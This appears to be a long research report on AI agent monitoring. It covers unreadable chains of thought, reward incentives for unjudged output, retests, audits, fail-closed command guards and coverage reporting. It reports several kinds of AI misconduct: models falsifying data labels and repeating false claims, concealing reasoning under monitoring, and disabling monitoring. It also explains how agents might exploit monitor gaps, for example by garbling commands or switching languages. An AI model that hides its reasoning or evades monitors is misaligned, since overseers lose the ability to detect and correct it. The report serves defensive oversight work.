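These scores cover only reasoning that led to a correct answer. Emmons and colleagues excluded the rest because hard problems can make a model's reasoning confused, and the researchers wanted to measure readability rather than ability. An overseer can't exclude failed tasks, so real transcripts probably contain more unreadable reasoning than these figures suggest, even if no agent is obscuring its reasoning on purpose.

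*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that three of the 14 models it covers, including DeepSeek's R1, often reasoned in a mixture of nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave a perfectly coherent answer. A model can evidently write unreadable reasoning and still finish its task.

But Emmons and colleagues had scored R1's reasoning at 99.2% for legibility. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* suggests one reason for the difference. It reports a rerun of the R1 experiment with the same code, changing only the company that hosted the model. Average illegibility fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no samples scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original run. Much of the gibberish seems to have come from how the first company ran the model, so an overseer who saw only the first transcripts might have blamed the model instead.

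Newer models' reasoning is still mostly readable but seems to be getting harder to follow. In results included in OpenAI's card, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 and has more phrases with no clear meaning. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) point to an OpenAI report on agent misconduct that printed plain-language translations beside excerpts of the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

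### How much control models have over their reasoning

Unreadable reasoning is deliberate only if the model can choose when to write it. Researchers test this control by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) reports that models' control was very poor in April 2026, and that they routinely failed even to leave out a specified word. METR also found that a small amount of extra training on such instructions raised four models' average success rate on unfamiliar instructions from 2.9% to 8.8%.

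Five months later, OpenAI reported a far larger increase. It used CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 such tasks by Yueh-Han and colleagues, and compared reasoning of similar length because long reasoning is harder to control. In samples of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In UK AISI's test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic reported a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind reported none for Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for reasoning length.

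The low scores of earlier models may have understated their control. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that models often fail these tests at the first word, because they strongly tend to open their reasoning in the same way. Giving the models examples to follow and help getting past that opening raised the average score from 8% to 49% for Qwen3-32B and from 3% to 37% for OLMo-3.1-32B.

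Even so, a model that can write its reasoning in capitals can't necessarily hide anything. Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models on several kinds of control over their reasoning and on how much a monitor could learn from it. In one test, the monitor had to identify which physics theorems a model had used. It did better on models that were good at adding to their reasoning or changing its style (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74) and worse on models that were good at leaving words out (−0.55 and −0.37). Other tests gave weaker or mixed results, and 12 models are too few for firm conclusions. But a single score for "control" evidently combines different abilities, and the ability to leave things out probably matters most here.

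The agent also has to finish its task. On hard enough problems a model needs to write out its reasoning, so leaving it out or garbling it should reduce the agent's performance somewhat. That loss is shrinking. UK AISI tested how well models solve mathematics problems without written reasoning. Astra got half the problems right when they would take a person 30.9 minutes, and Sol when they would take 3.6 minutes, although Astra's figure may be too high if its training data contained some of the problems.

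### What the agent would have to know

An agent trying to defeat a particular monitor would need to know what that monitor can't judge, which isn't the same as what people find hard to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* makes the related point that a strong model's reasoning may be unclear to a weaker one, and companies may prefer weak monitors because they are cheap.

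*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates what the reasoning contains from what a monitor can get out of it. The conditional mutual information I(Z; O | X) measures how much the reasoning Z reduces uncertainty about the output O (an answer or action) for someone who already knows the prompt X. If it is zero, no monitor can learn anything about the output from the reasoning. If it is positive, an ideal monitor could learn something, but a real one may not be able to.

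An agent could write less informative reasoning without knowing anything about the monitor. To exploit the difference between the ideal monitor and the real one, it would have to know the real one's weaknesses.

Models seem to be aware, in general terms, that people test them. OpenAI had Astra and Sol redo the final step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and the possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning on 9.6% of them and in Sol's on 2.8%. These figures don't count any awareness that the models didn't write down.

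Models may also learn about monitoring from their training data. Van Deventer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Haskins and colleagues in which models were trained on documents about monitoring. How well a model could control its reasoning predicted how much it obscured that reasoning after this training.

All of this shows that agents know monitors exist, but not that any agent knows how long an output must be for a company's monitor to time out, or which subjects the monitor refuses to read. An agent could learn such things while working if the software notified it each time a check returned no verdict, so a company has some control over whether agents learn them.

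### Whether agents have a reason

An agent that has done nothing wrong usually gains nothing from a missing verdict, so evidence of misconduct and concealment is also evidence about whether the agent had a motive to make its output unjudgeable. In the 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. It raised none at the highest level, which is for misconduct that is part of a broader plan.

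Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to, and that it sometimes disclosed less merely because it knew about a monitor.

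Misconduct therefore looks rarer in Astra than in its predecessor, but the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that OpenAI based much of its evidence of good behaviour on the model's reasoning, which had become less informative. The fall from 73 flags to 34 could partly reflect fewer admissions in that reasoning. Apollo's count of false labels doesn't have this weakness, but Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo warns that the low rates it found are therefore not strong evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

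### How training can reward a missing verdict

Training can produce unjudgeable output even if the model does not know about the monitor or want to hide anything. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a judge or a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the ways of working that earned higher rewards more common. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, describes this as a search for reasoning that makes a high reward more likely. If unjudged attempts earn a good reward, training will favour whatever made them unjudged.

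Suppose that misconduct earns a reward of 1 if the judge misses it and 0 if the judge catches it, and that the judge catches 75% of it. Misconduct then earns 0.25 on average. If the training software gives a default reward of 0.5 when the judge returns no verdict, misconduct earns twice as much when it goes unjudged, and training will favour misconduct that the judge can't read. If the default is 0, misconduct earns less when it goes unjudged.

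In this example, a misbehaving agent does better by going unjudged whenever the default is above 0.25. More generally, if the judge catches a share c of misconduct, the limit is 1 − c, so a better judge requires a lower default. If the judge catches 95% of misconduct, the limit is 0.05, and even a default of 0.1 is too high.

The average catch rate can also be misleading. Suppose that half of the misconduct is blatant, and the judge catches all of it but only half of the rest, for 75% overall. Blatant misconduct then scores 0 when judged, so any default above 0 would reward an agent for keeping it from being judged. Krishnaswamy and colleagues set the condition that withholding information should never improve a classifier's result. Only a default of 0 meets that condition for every kind of misconduct.

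Discarding unjudged attempts is not neutral. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below. Discarding an attempt has neither effect, so it is equivalent to giving the attempt the average reward. If that average is 0.6, discarding unjudged attempts is more generous than giving them 0.5.

A generous default score can also encourage unreadable output from an agent that never misbehaves. If honest work on a very hard task scores only 0.1 on average and an unreadable attempt gets 0.5, the agent will score higher by being unreadable.

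### What a default of zero costs

A default reward of 0 penalizes honest output that the judge couldn't read. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 on average when it gets a verdict. If the judge fails on 4% of it, the average falls to about 0.77. But if the judge refuses a quarter of the work on one subject, roughly as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the COVID-19 passages, the average for that subject falls to 0.6. The agent might respond by writing more clearly, which would be good, but it might instead leave out legitimate technical detail. When a server fault caused the missing verdict, the agent learns nothing useful from the penalty, and the company can avoid it by running the judge again before assigning a reward.

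A default of 0 also gives the agent a reason to mislead the judge, because misconduct that the judge reads and clears still earns 1. Applying the default to the reasoning itself is especially risky. Emmons and colleagues advise against training models on their legibility and completeness scores, because a measure tends to become less accurate once it is a target. A model could learn to write reasoning that is easy to read but explains little.

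Training that judges only the final output doesn't completely remove this risk. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways such training can still affect the reasoning. A model that learns to make its output look safe may start making its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make safe-looking output more likely, because the output follows from the reasoning, so training rewards both.

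The default reward example is a calculation, not an observation of a real model. OpenAI reports that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and it is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and it found that this control increased along with the model's ability to work without written reasoning. A default reward for unjudged output could have contributed, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that it did.

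### Telling accident from purpose

An overseer can rarely tell from a single unreadable passage why it is unreadable. The overseer can learn more from many such passages by checking where they occur, what happens when the agent restates its work, and whether they become rarer under a stricter rule for unjudged output. The table shows the pattern to expect from each of four causes.

| Cause | Gaps cluster at consequential steps | Agent restates its work | Rule becomes stricter |
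|---|---|---|---|
| Server fault | Not usually | Gap disappears, as it would on a rerun | No change |
| Judge refuses the subject | Often | Gap may remain | Little change |
| Habit from training | If unjudged output earned more there | Gap may disappear | Little change until retraining |
| Deliberate concealment | Probably | Gap remains, or the new account is false | Fewer gaps, if the agent knows the rule |

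Clustering is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 50 are consequential, such as deleting data or changing permissions, and the monitor leaves 40 of the 1,000 unjudged. If the gaps were unrelated to the kind of step, about two of the 40 would be consequential, so finding 12 would look suspicious. But if all 50 consequential steps involve computer security and the monitor refuses to read a quarter of such text, an honest agent would also produce about 12. The overseer therefore needs to know how often the same monitor fails to judge consequential steps known to be benign.

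UK AISI found such a cluster in long simulated cyberattacks. The interface users get is supposed to supply summaries of Astra's reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing. An overseer who had only the summaries might well suspect concealment, but UK AISI reports that the interface did not supply them consistently.

Clustering is also central to a disagreement about Astra. OpenAI tested Astra with the methods of *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning and answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer. Nobody told the model to hide anything, but the monitor learned less from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline came entirely from tests where the reasoning could be held against the model, including those on destructive actions, sabotage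 and health questions. It also quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, who attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence.

OpenAI found that most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was more often empty or nearly empty. When it compared longer samples of equal length, the difference between the models largely disappeared for sabotage and for one set of health questions, which is consistent with a model that needs to write less. The difference remained for destructive actions and for another set of health questions, where something planted in the task had influenced Astra's answers but Astra gave an unrelated justification in its reasoning.

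Comparing samples of equal length can't settle whether the gaps are deliberate, though, because a model might write less in order to reveal less. Deliberate gaps also might not cluster around harmful steps, since the agent could leave harmless steps unreadable too.

Asking an agent to restate its output takes little effort, and it works best when the problem is only in the writing. R1 wrote pages of gibberish and then gave coherent answers, so a model can fail to write clearly and then succeed soon after. But if an agent fails to restate its output, that doesn't prove it was being unclear on purpose. When OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning easier to monitor, the model seemed unable to do so.

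A clear restatement doesn't prove innocence either. Davies and Bearman explain that a model's reasoning can be a plausible justification for an answer it had already settled on, and a later explanation could have the same fault. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its original false claim. The overseer should therefore compare the restatement with records the agent can't alter. If an agent says it updated a test but the file history shows it deleted the test, the contradiction is much stronger evidence against the agent than the unjudgeable output was.

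A company can also change the rule for unjudged work and see whether the gaps change. It could tell a randomly chosen half of its agents that they will have to redo any unjudged work, and leave the rule unchanged for the others. Suppose 4% of segments go unjudged under the old rule and 1.5% under the new one. The rule can't affect server faults, so the agents must have had some control over the difference. They may still have been honest, because an honest agent that wants to avoid repeating its work will also write more clearly. It would be more suspicious if the gaps fell mainly at consequential steps, provided the monitor could already read innocent steps of the same kind under the old rule.

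If the rate doesn't fall, the agents aren't necessarily innocent. They may not have understood the rule, or training may have given them a habit that an instruction doesn't change. An agent that recognised the experiment could also keep producing unjudgeable output at the old rate. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raised the question of whether models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor when they know someone is reading it. A randomised trial could answer the equivalent question about unjudged output, but only for the agents, monitor and rule it tested.

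## Choosing between a second look, a hold and a block

A company can act without knowing why a segment went unjudged. It can look at the segment again by other means, hold the work until a person has read it, or block it. A second look usually takes the least effort, so it makes sense to try that first.

### What repeating a failed test achieves

Prenatal laboratories have measured how often a second attempt works. In *Analysis of retest reliability for pregnant women undergoing cfDNA testing*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied 9,871 women at a hospital in Fujian, China. The first blood test gave no result for 111 of them, and a retest gave a result for 107 of those 111.

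The laboratory chose the kind of retest based on why the first test had failed. It reanalysed the same blood for 99 women, nearly all of whose tests had failed because of technical noise, and got a result every time. The other 12 gave fresh blood, mostly because the first sample had too little fetal DNA or an odd sex-chromosome reading, and eight of them got a result.

The new results were less reliable than first-time ones. Thirteen of the 107 were abnormal, and diagnostic tests on ten of those pregnancies confirmed a chromosomal abnormality in only two. He and colleagues count the other 11 as false positives, although three of those women declined the diagnostic test. That gives a false-positive rate of 10.1% (11 of 109). There were no false positives among 168 women whose first test had worked, though with a group that small the true rate could still be about 2%. All 13 abnormal results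 apparently came from reanalysing the original blood. If that blood had degraded, reanalysing it could produce a result without correcting the problem.

*Prenatal Genome-Wide Cell-Free DNA Screening* (Pedrola Vidal, Roselló Piera and colleagues, 2024) reports 88 inconclusive first samples at a hospital in Valencia. Doctors took a second sample in 74 of these cases and got a result in 62. Four of the 62 results (6.5%) were high-risk, compared with 3.4% of all patients. This is weak evidence that abnormalities are more common when the first test fails, because even at the 3.4% rate, four or more of 62 results would be high-risk about one time in six.

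A retest helps if it changes whatever made the first test fail. A company can rerun the monitor after a time-out, split a segment that was too long, try a different model if the first one refused, or supply a missing user prompt.

The company should also expect more errors in the verdicts it recovers. In the invented week of 10,000 segments, the 400 unjudged ones contain about four cases of misconduct if the likelihood ratio of 3.75 from the seeded test is right. A second monitor that wrongly flagged 10% of segments without misconduct would raise about 40 false alarms and catch perhaps three of the four cases. Reviewers would read about 43 segments instead of 400, but they would have to check each flag before treating it as misconduct.

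### Judges that go and find evidence

Sometimes no monitor could reach a sound verdict from the transcript, because the transcript doesn't contain the answer. For example, an agent may report that it restored a database, but only the database can show whether it did. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that can look for such evidence before deciding. An ordinary judge answers from what it receives, while an "agentic" judge can also open files, run code, query a database or search the web, and use what it finds to decide what to check next. Some of these judges look for more evidence only when what they already have is too weak.

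In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to give a judge tools. They collected 516 records of agents attempting 155 tasks, each labeled as a success or a failure. For the tasks on files, databases and office software, they replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the computer as the agent had left it. Judges with tools had an average F1 score 0.13 higher than judges that only read the record. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Even with tools, the average was only 0.72, though the two models tested with tools are now old.

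A conventional program can do better still when someone knows in advance what to check. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of marking 120 completed computer tasks. A program that inspected the application's final state agreed with human markers on 113 tasks, while an AI judge that read the agent's record agreed on 95. This experiment and AJ-Bench both concern whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they misbehaved. The difference may be smaller for misconduct visible in the transcript, and larger for misconduct the agent left out of its account.

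Giving a judge extra tools doesn't help with every kind of judgement. You et al. found no uniform advantage for agentic judges on three common benchmarks, and on one of them only one of five such judges clearly beat ordinary reasoning models. Those benchmarks ask a judge to choose between two fixed pieces of text, so there is often no outside evidence for tools to find. Agentic judges are also slower and more expensive, and material they open may contain planted instructions (prompt injection). A company that lets a judge inspect an agent's files should therefore give it a read-only copy.

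### A guarantee that covers only the verdicts given

Some segments will still have no reliable verdict after a second look. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a way to decide when to accept a judge's verdict, when to look for evidence and when to abstain. The judge in the paper decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct.

1. The judge answers true or false, and the software records the probability p that the judge gave to "true". Its uncertainty is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 0.5.
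2. The researchers run the judge on questions whose answers they know. For each possible uncertainty threshold, they count the verdicts that fall within it and how many of those are wrong.
3. They calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, to allow for luck in the sample. If 10 of 200 verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper limit is about 8.3%.
4. They pick the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the upper limit within a chosen target, such as 10%.
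5. When the judge is too uncertain, the system adds three web search results to the prompt and the judge answers again. A second threshold, which the researchers set jointly with the first, determines whether the system accepts this answer.
6. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and marks the case for human review.

In every configuration that Badshah and colleagues tested, the average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within the target. The mathematical guarantee holds only for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main experiments searched many pairs for the best one. Correcting for that search reduced coverage on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, from 74% to 30% at a target error rate of 20%.

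On HotpotQA, a second look raised coverage far more when the judge was given search results. At the same target, Qwen3-8B reached 5% coverage on its own, 7% when asked to check its own verdict, and 74% with search results. Badshah and colleagues conclude that the evidence caused the improvement, and write that the methods without retrieval reached at most 7%. But their table gives 57% for one of those methods, which used the search prompt without any search results, so much of the gain may have come from the prompt.

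The guarantee's main limitation for an overseer is that it doesn't cover cases where the system abstains. Badshah and colleagues excluded those cases from the automated evaluation and did not carry out the human review. In a monitoring system, every accepted verdict could be correct while all the remaining misconduct was in the cases marked for review.

A limit on the overall error rate is also too easy to meet when misconduct is rare, since a monitor that cleared everything in the invented week would be wrong only about 0.25% of the time. The company would need a separate limit on the share of misconduct that the monitor wrongly clears, and would have to set it using seeded transcripts. Badshah and colleagues add that any change to the task, the judge or the model being judged requires recalibration, so a change in the agent's writing could invalidate the old calibration.

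### Auditing a random sample

A company can find out what its unjudged segments contain by having people read a random sample of them. Hansen and Hurwitz described the equivalent method for surveys in 1946. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, 2018) explains that everyone in the survey first gets a cheap questionnaire by post. Interviewers then visit a subsample of the people who didn't reply, which costs much more per person. The Census Bureau does something similar for the American Community Survey, according to the research organisation NORC. It tries post, then telephone, and selects a subsample of the households that still haven't answered.

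Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 400 unjudged segments and find misconduct in three. Each segment they read stands for four, so the estimate is

24 + 400 × (3 / 100) = 36 cases in 10,000 segments, or 0.36%.

The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.26% to 0.58%. It is slightly too wide because the standard formula doesn't account for reviewers having read a quarter of the 400 segments. The worst-case bounds for the same week are 0.24% and 4.24%, so by reading 50 segments a week for two weeks, reviewers removed more than nine tenths of the uncertainty without assuming anything about why the verdicts were missing.

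The audit also checks the seeded test. The test's likelihood ratio of 3.75 implies misconduct in about 0.9% of unjudged segments, whereas the audit found it in 3%. The audit's interval for that share is 0.6% to 8.5%, so the two results are consistent, but the company would have some reason to suspect that its seeded transcripts were too easy to judge.

If the 100 segments contained no misconduct, the estimate for the other 300 would be zero, but those 300 could still contain some. If there were ten cases among the 400, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 5% of the time, so a clean audit would still be just about compatible with an overall rate of 0.34%. If there were only four cases, as the seeded test suggests, the sample would miss all four nearly a third of the time.

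The sample has to be random because people who choose their own cases will pick convenient ones. Thompson and colleagues note that survey staff may go after "quick wins", meaning people who resemble those who have already replied. Reviewers might likewise start with short segments in a familiar programming language, which are probably the least like the segments the monitor could not judge.

A random sample doesn't have to give every item the same chance of being chosen. Thompson and colleagues compare sampling every industry at the same rate with sampling more heavily where fewer businesses have replied. A company could similarly read 80 of 100 refusals and only 20 of 300 segments lost in a server outage. Each case of misconduct found in a refusal would then count as 1.25 cases, and each one found in an outage segment would count as 15. This design finds more misconduct if it is more likely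 to be in the refusals, but a single unexpected case in the outage segments would change the estimated total a great deal.

The audit won't resolve every gap. If reviewers can't decide on 5 of the 100 segments, those represent about 20 of the 400, and the worst-case range is still 0.2 percentage points wide. Segments with no record can't be audited, so the company has to count them separately and investigate them through other records, such as logs of which files changed while the agent was running.

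### When a review is worth its cost

An audit estimates how much misconduct there is. To decide whether to review a particular segment, the company can compare the cost of the review with the harm it would prevent. Let p be the probability of misconduct, H the harm if nobody catches it and C the cost of a review. Letting the segment pass costs pH on average, and reviewing it costs C, if a review always catches misconduct in time. The company should therefore review the segment when

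p > C / H.

If a review costs $50 and undetected misconduct costs $10,000, the threshold for review is 0.5%. An ordinary segment has a 0.25% chance of misconduct, which is below the threshold. If the monitor cannot judge the segment, the ratio of 3.75 raises that chance to about 0.93%, and the company should review it.

That conclusion is fairly robust to errors in the ratio. The seeded test's 95% interval for the ratio, 2.4 to 5.9, gives probabilities between 0.6% and 1.5%, all above the threshold, and any ratio above about 2 would be enough to justify a review. A time-out with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 0.25%, which is too low to justify one.

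The result depends more on how much harm a review can still prevent. If the monitoring is offline and half the damage has already happened, the threshold for review doubles to 1%, and the unjudged segment no longer meets it. Holding the work until someone has read it keeps the full benefit of the review but delays the work. Blocking it avoids both the harm and the review, but loses the work's value if it was honest.

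The table compares the average costs, assuming that the $50 includes any cost of delay and that honest work is worth $200.

| Response | Average cost | Ordinary segment (0.25%) | Unjudged segment (0.93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it pass | p × $10,000 | $25 | $93 |
| Hold it for review | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Block it | (1 − p) × $200 | about $200 | $198 |

With these figures, blocking is cheaper than a review only if p exceeds 75%, and a missing verdict alone will rarely raise p close to that. If the agent controls something so valuable that undetected misconduct would cost $1 million, the threshold for a review is 0.005%, and even an ordinary segment that the monitor has cleared would exceed it. The company should then restrict what the agent can do instead of relying on people to read everything.

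These calculations treat the probability of misconduct as fixed. If an agent can cause gaps, letting unjudged work pass may lead it to cause more, so the company has a reason to review segments that fall somewhat below the threshold. Auditing a random quarter of unjudged segments wouldn't remove the incentive to cause gaps, because three quarters of the misconduct hidden in them would go unread, whereas a monitor that catches 75% of the misconduct it reads misses only a quarter.

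### Fail-open and fail-closed

When a check runs before an action takes effect, the software needs a default for cases with no verdict. A fail-open system lets the action through, and a fail-closed system stops it. If each of the 400 unjudged segments held one action awaiting approval, a fail-open system would let through about four cases of misconduct. A fail-closed system would stop those four and about 396 innocent actions. During a server outage, a fail-closed system would also halt every agent, while a fail-open system would leave them all unchecked.

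In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that tends to fail closed. CARE checks the commands an agent sends to a computer's shell, the program that runs typed instructions. It first rewrites each command in a standard form, undoing simple disguises. It then scores the command's structure, its purpose, the files it touches and its resemblance to known attacks. CARE allows the command if the total score is low and denies it if the total is high.

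For a total in between, CARE denies the command if it finds one of several strong warning signs, and otherwise asks an AI judge told to deny when uncertain. If CARE can't parse a command, it denies it when the text contains signs of high risk, so that an agent can't get a dangerous command through by garbling it. Other unparseable commands go on to the remaining checks. The default therefore depends on the remaining evidence, which seems better than a single rule for every failure.

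On a test set of 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, CARE stopped 75.9% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked three safe ones (0.9%). Liu and colleagues also tested a version that had no AI judge and blocked every command with an in-between score. It stopped the same share of dangerous commands but wrongly blocked six safe ones. The judge halved the false blocks in this test, but a difference of three commands is too small to be sure of.

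The judge did much worse on 600 commands that an AI model had written in response to harmful requests. The researchers ran the commands in an isolated environment and counted how many got past the guard and executed successfully.

| Guard | Harmful commands that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74.8% |
| CARE with the AI judge | 52.5% |
| CARE without the judge, blocking every doubtful command | 37.3% |

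Although the judge was instructed to deny commands when uncertain, it let through about 90 that the stricter version would have stopped. Such an instruction has no effect when a judge is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been lenient because the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had written the commands. A company that uses one model as both agent and monitor could have the same problem.

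Stricter defaults can also make a guard useless. Granite Guardian, a general safety model from IBM, cut the harm to 26.3%, but it blocked 45.9% of the safe commands in the main test set. When agents had up to five turns to complete harmless tasks, they finished 49.3% of them under Granite Guardian, compared with 65.3% both with no guard and with the full version of CARE. CARE denied only four commands in the whole test.

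When dangerous commands are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the monitor seldom blocks innocent commands. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, the full version of CARE would stop about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 innocent ones. A company therefore shouldn't conclude from a block that the agent misbehaved.

### Too few reviewers

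Reviewers who can read 50 segments a week can't keep up with 400 unjudged ones, but a second look can reduce the number before they start. Suppose 300 of the 400 were lost in a server outage and 100 were refusals. Running the monitor again might produce verdicts on 295 of the outage group, and a different model might judge 70 of the refusals, leaving 35 segments with no verdict. If the two monitors wrongly flag 2% and 10% of what they read, respectively, they will add about 13 false alarms. Reviewers could read all 48 in a week, though they still have their ordinary flags to read.

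When there is more work than time, reviewing one segment means leaving another unread. Reviewers should start with the segments where the probability of misconduct multiplied by the harm is highest relative to the time needed to read them. They should also set aside part of the week for randomly chosen segments, because if they read only the ones they consider risky, they will never discover that they have misjudged which segments are risky.

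### Delay

A long-running agent may lose much of its value if it has to wait overnight for approval, which is a stronger objection to human review than to automated checks. CARE added an average of 2.3 milliseconds per command, because only 23 of the 549 commands in the main test went to the AI judge. Agentic judges take longer, and You and colleagues list that delay as a limit on using them while an agent is running.

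The company can hold individual actions instead of the whole agent. If a segment goes unjudged while the agent is editing a private copy of the code, the agent can carry on, because a reviewer can discard the edits later. The company would hold any step that is hard to reverse, such as deleting data, sending a message outside the company or changing permissions. But a hold mustn't turn into approval when nobody responds in time, because the agent could then get any held action through by waiting.

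### Legitimate work that looks unusual

Monitors are likely to fail more often on some kinds of honest work, such as code in a rare programming language or notes in a language scarce in the monitor's training data. People who depend on such work would face more holds and blocks than others despite doing nothing wrong. The difference can be large. CARE wrongly blocked 0.9% of safe commands in the main test but between 8% and 13% in three further tests, which included some safe commands that Liu and colleagues had chosen because they looked dangerous.

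Part of the remedy is to calculate the likelihood ratio separately for each kind of work, as in the earlier example of long and short segments. If a monitor returns no verdict on 2% of English segments and 20% of Finnish ones, whether or not they contain misconduct, a missing verdict on a Finnish segment is no reason to review it.

An agent could exploit this allowance by switching to Finnish to reduce scrutiny, so the company should base the allowance on something the agent doesn't choose, such as the language of the user's request. If the user wrote in English and the agent took its notes in Finnish, the choice of language needs an explanation. A monitor that can read Finnish is the better long-term solution, because the allowance leaves a fifth of the Finnish work unjudged.

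### Asking the agent to do the work again

A company can often avoid both a hold and a block by having the agent redo the work in a form the monitor can read. The agent might split one long command into several short ones, replace encoded text with plain text, or explain each deletion as it makes it. If this costs $30 in computing and delay, adding the average harm from missed misconduct brings the total to about $41, which is still less than the $50 review in the earlier example. This assumes the monitor misses misconduct at the same rate as in the seeded test, where it cleared about 12% of the misconduct on which it gave a verdict.

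An innocent agent loses little by redoing its work in a readable form, but an agent that made its work unreadable to hide something has to reveal it, give it up or find another disguise. The company should keep the original and compare it with the new version, because the agent could remove the misconduct when it redoes the work. The agent should also work under conditions that make tampering harder, such as full logging and no permission to run encoded commands, just as drug testers may watch a person provide a second sample.

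The company has to limit the number of attempts. CARE misses about 24% of dangerous commands. If each rewording had an independent 24% chance of getting through, an agent with three attempts would succeed 56% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but an agent that sees which versions fail might do even better by learning from them. After a second failure, it would be safer to hold the work for a person and not tell the agent which feature of its output the monitor couldn't read.

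Each request to redo work also reveals that the monitor probably failed. The company can make these requests less revealing by occasionally asking for a second version of work that the monitor has already cleared. Each extra version costs another $30, but the company can compare the verdicts on both versions and learn how much the verdicts depend on the way the agent wrote the work.

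## Reporting how much was seen

Suppose a company reports that its monitor gave a verdict on 99.5% of a million agent sessions. The other 5,000 sessions got no verdict, and the percentage doesn't show whether they were routine coding or work on the monitor itself.

The table breaks down the same million hypothetical sessions. A session counts as high-risk if the agent had permission to delete data or change who can access it. The company can look up an agent's permissions even if nobody logged the session, so it can classify sessions it never saw.

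| Deployment | Sessions | No verdict | Coverage | Coverage of high-risk sessions | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coding platform | 900,000 | 900 | 99.9% | 99.8% of 9,000 | Time-outs |
| Model evaluations | 60,000 | 600 | 99.0% | 98.0% of 3,000 | Refusals |
| Model training | 38,000 | 1,900 | 95.0% | 90.0% of 7,600 | Transcripts too long |
| Engineers' own setups | 2,000 | 1,600 | 20.0% | 10.0% of 400 | No log |
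| All | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 99.5% | 94.0% of 20,000 | |

High-risk sessions are 12 times as likely to lack a verdict as sessions in general. The overall coverage figure also hides changes in the small deployments. It would still round to 99.5% if the monitor stopped covering engineers' own setups. The last column matters because a rerun would close only some of these gaps.

Real monitoring gaps are also concentrated in particular places. The trade publication SecurityBrief reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's traffic was outside its monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local setups. Agents can create such gaps themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

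A percentage of sessions also gives a two-minute session the same weight as one that ran for three days. If the 5,000 unjudged sessions were on average 40 times as long as the others, they would contain about 17% of the agents' work.

A monitor can judge every action in a run without judging the run as a whole. OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Without that kind of monitoring, a company could report full coverage of actions even though no monitor had assessed them together.

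### What companies publish about their monitoring

GovAI looked at what outsiders could learn from published figures on offline monitoring. It knew of only two companies that had published any, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are seeded transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI concluded that outsiders still couldn't assess how well either company's monitoring works overall.

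Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but that result covers only the misconduct employees noticed. If they noticed five obvious cases out of 50, a monitor that caught those five and nothing else would score 100%.

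The table lists GovAI's five recommendations beside what Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research found in the companies' publications by November 2026.

| GovAI's recommendation | What the companies had published |
|---|---|
| Report the share of output monitored, for each type of deployment | Nearly complete coverage, but only on Anthropic's "most-used internal platform" and in "most" of OpenAI's deployment settings |
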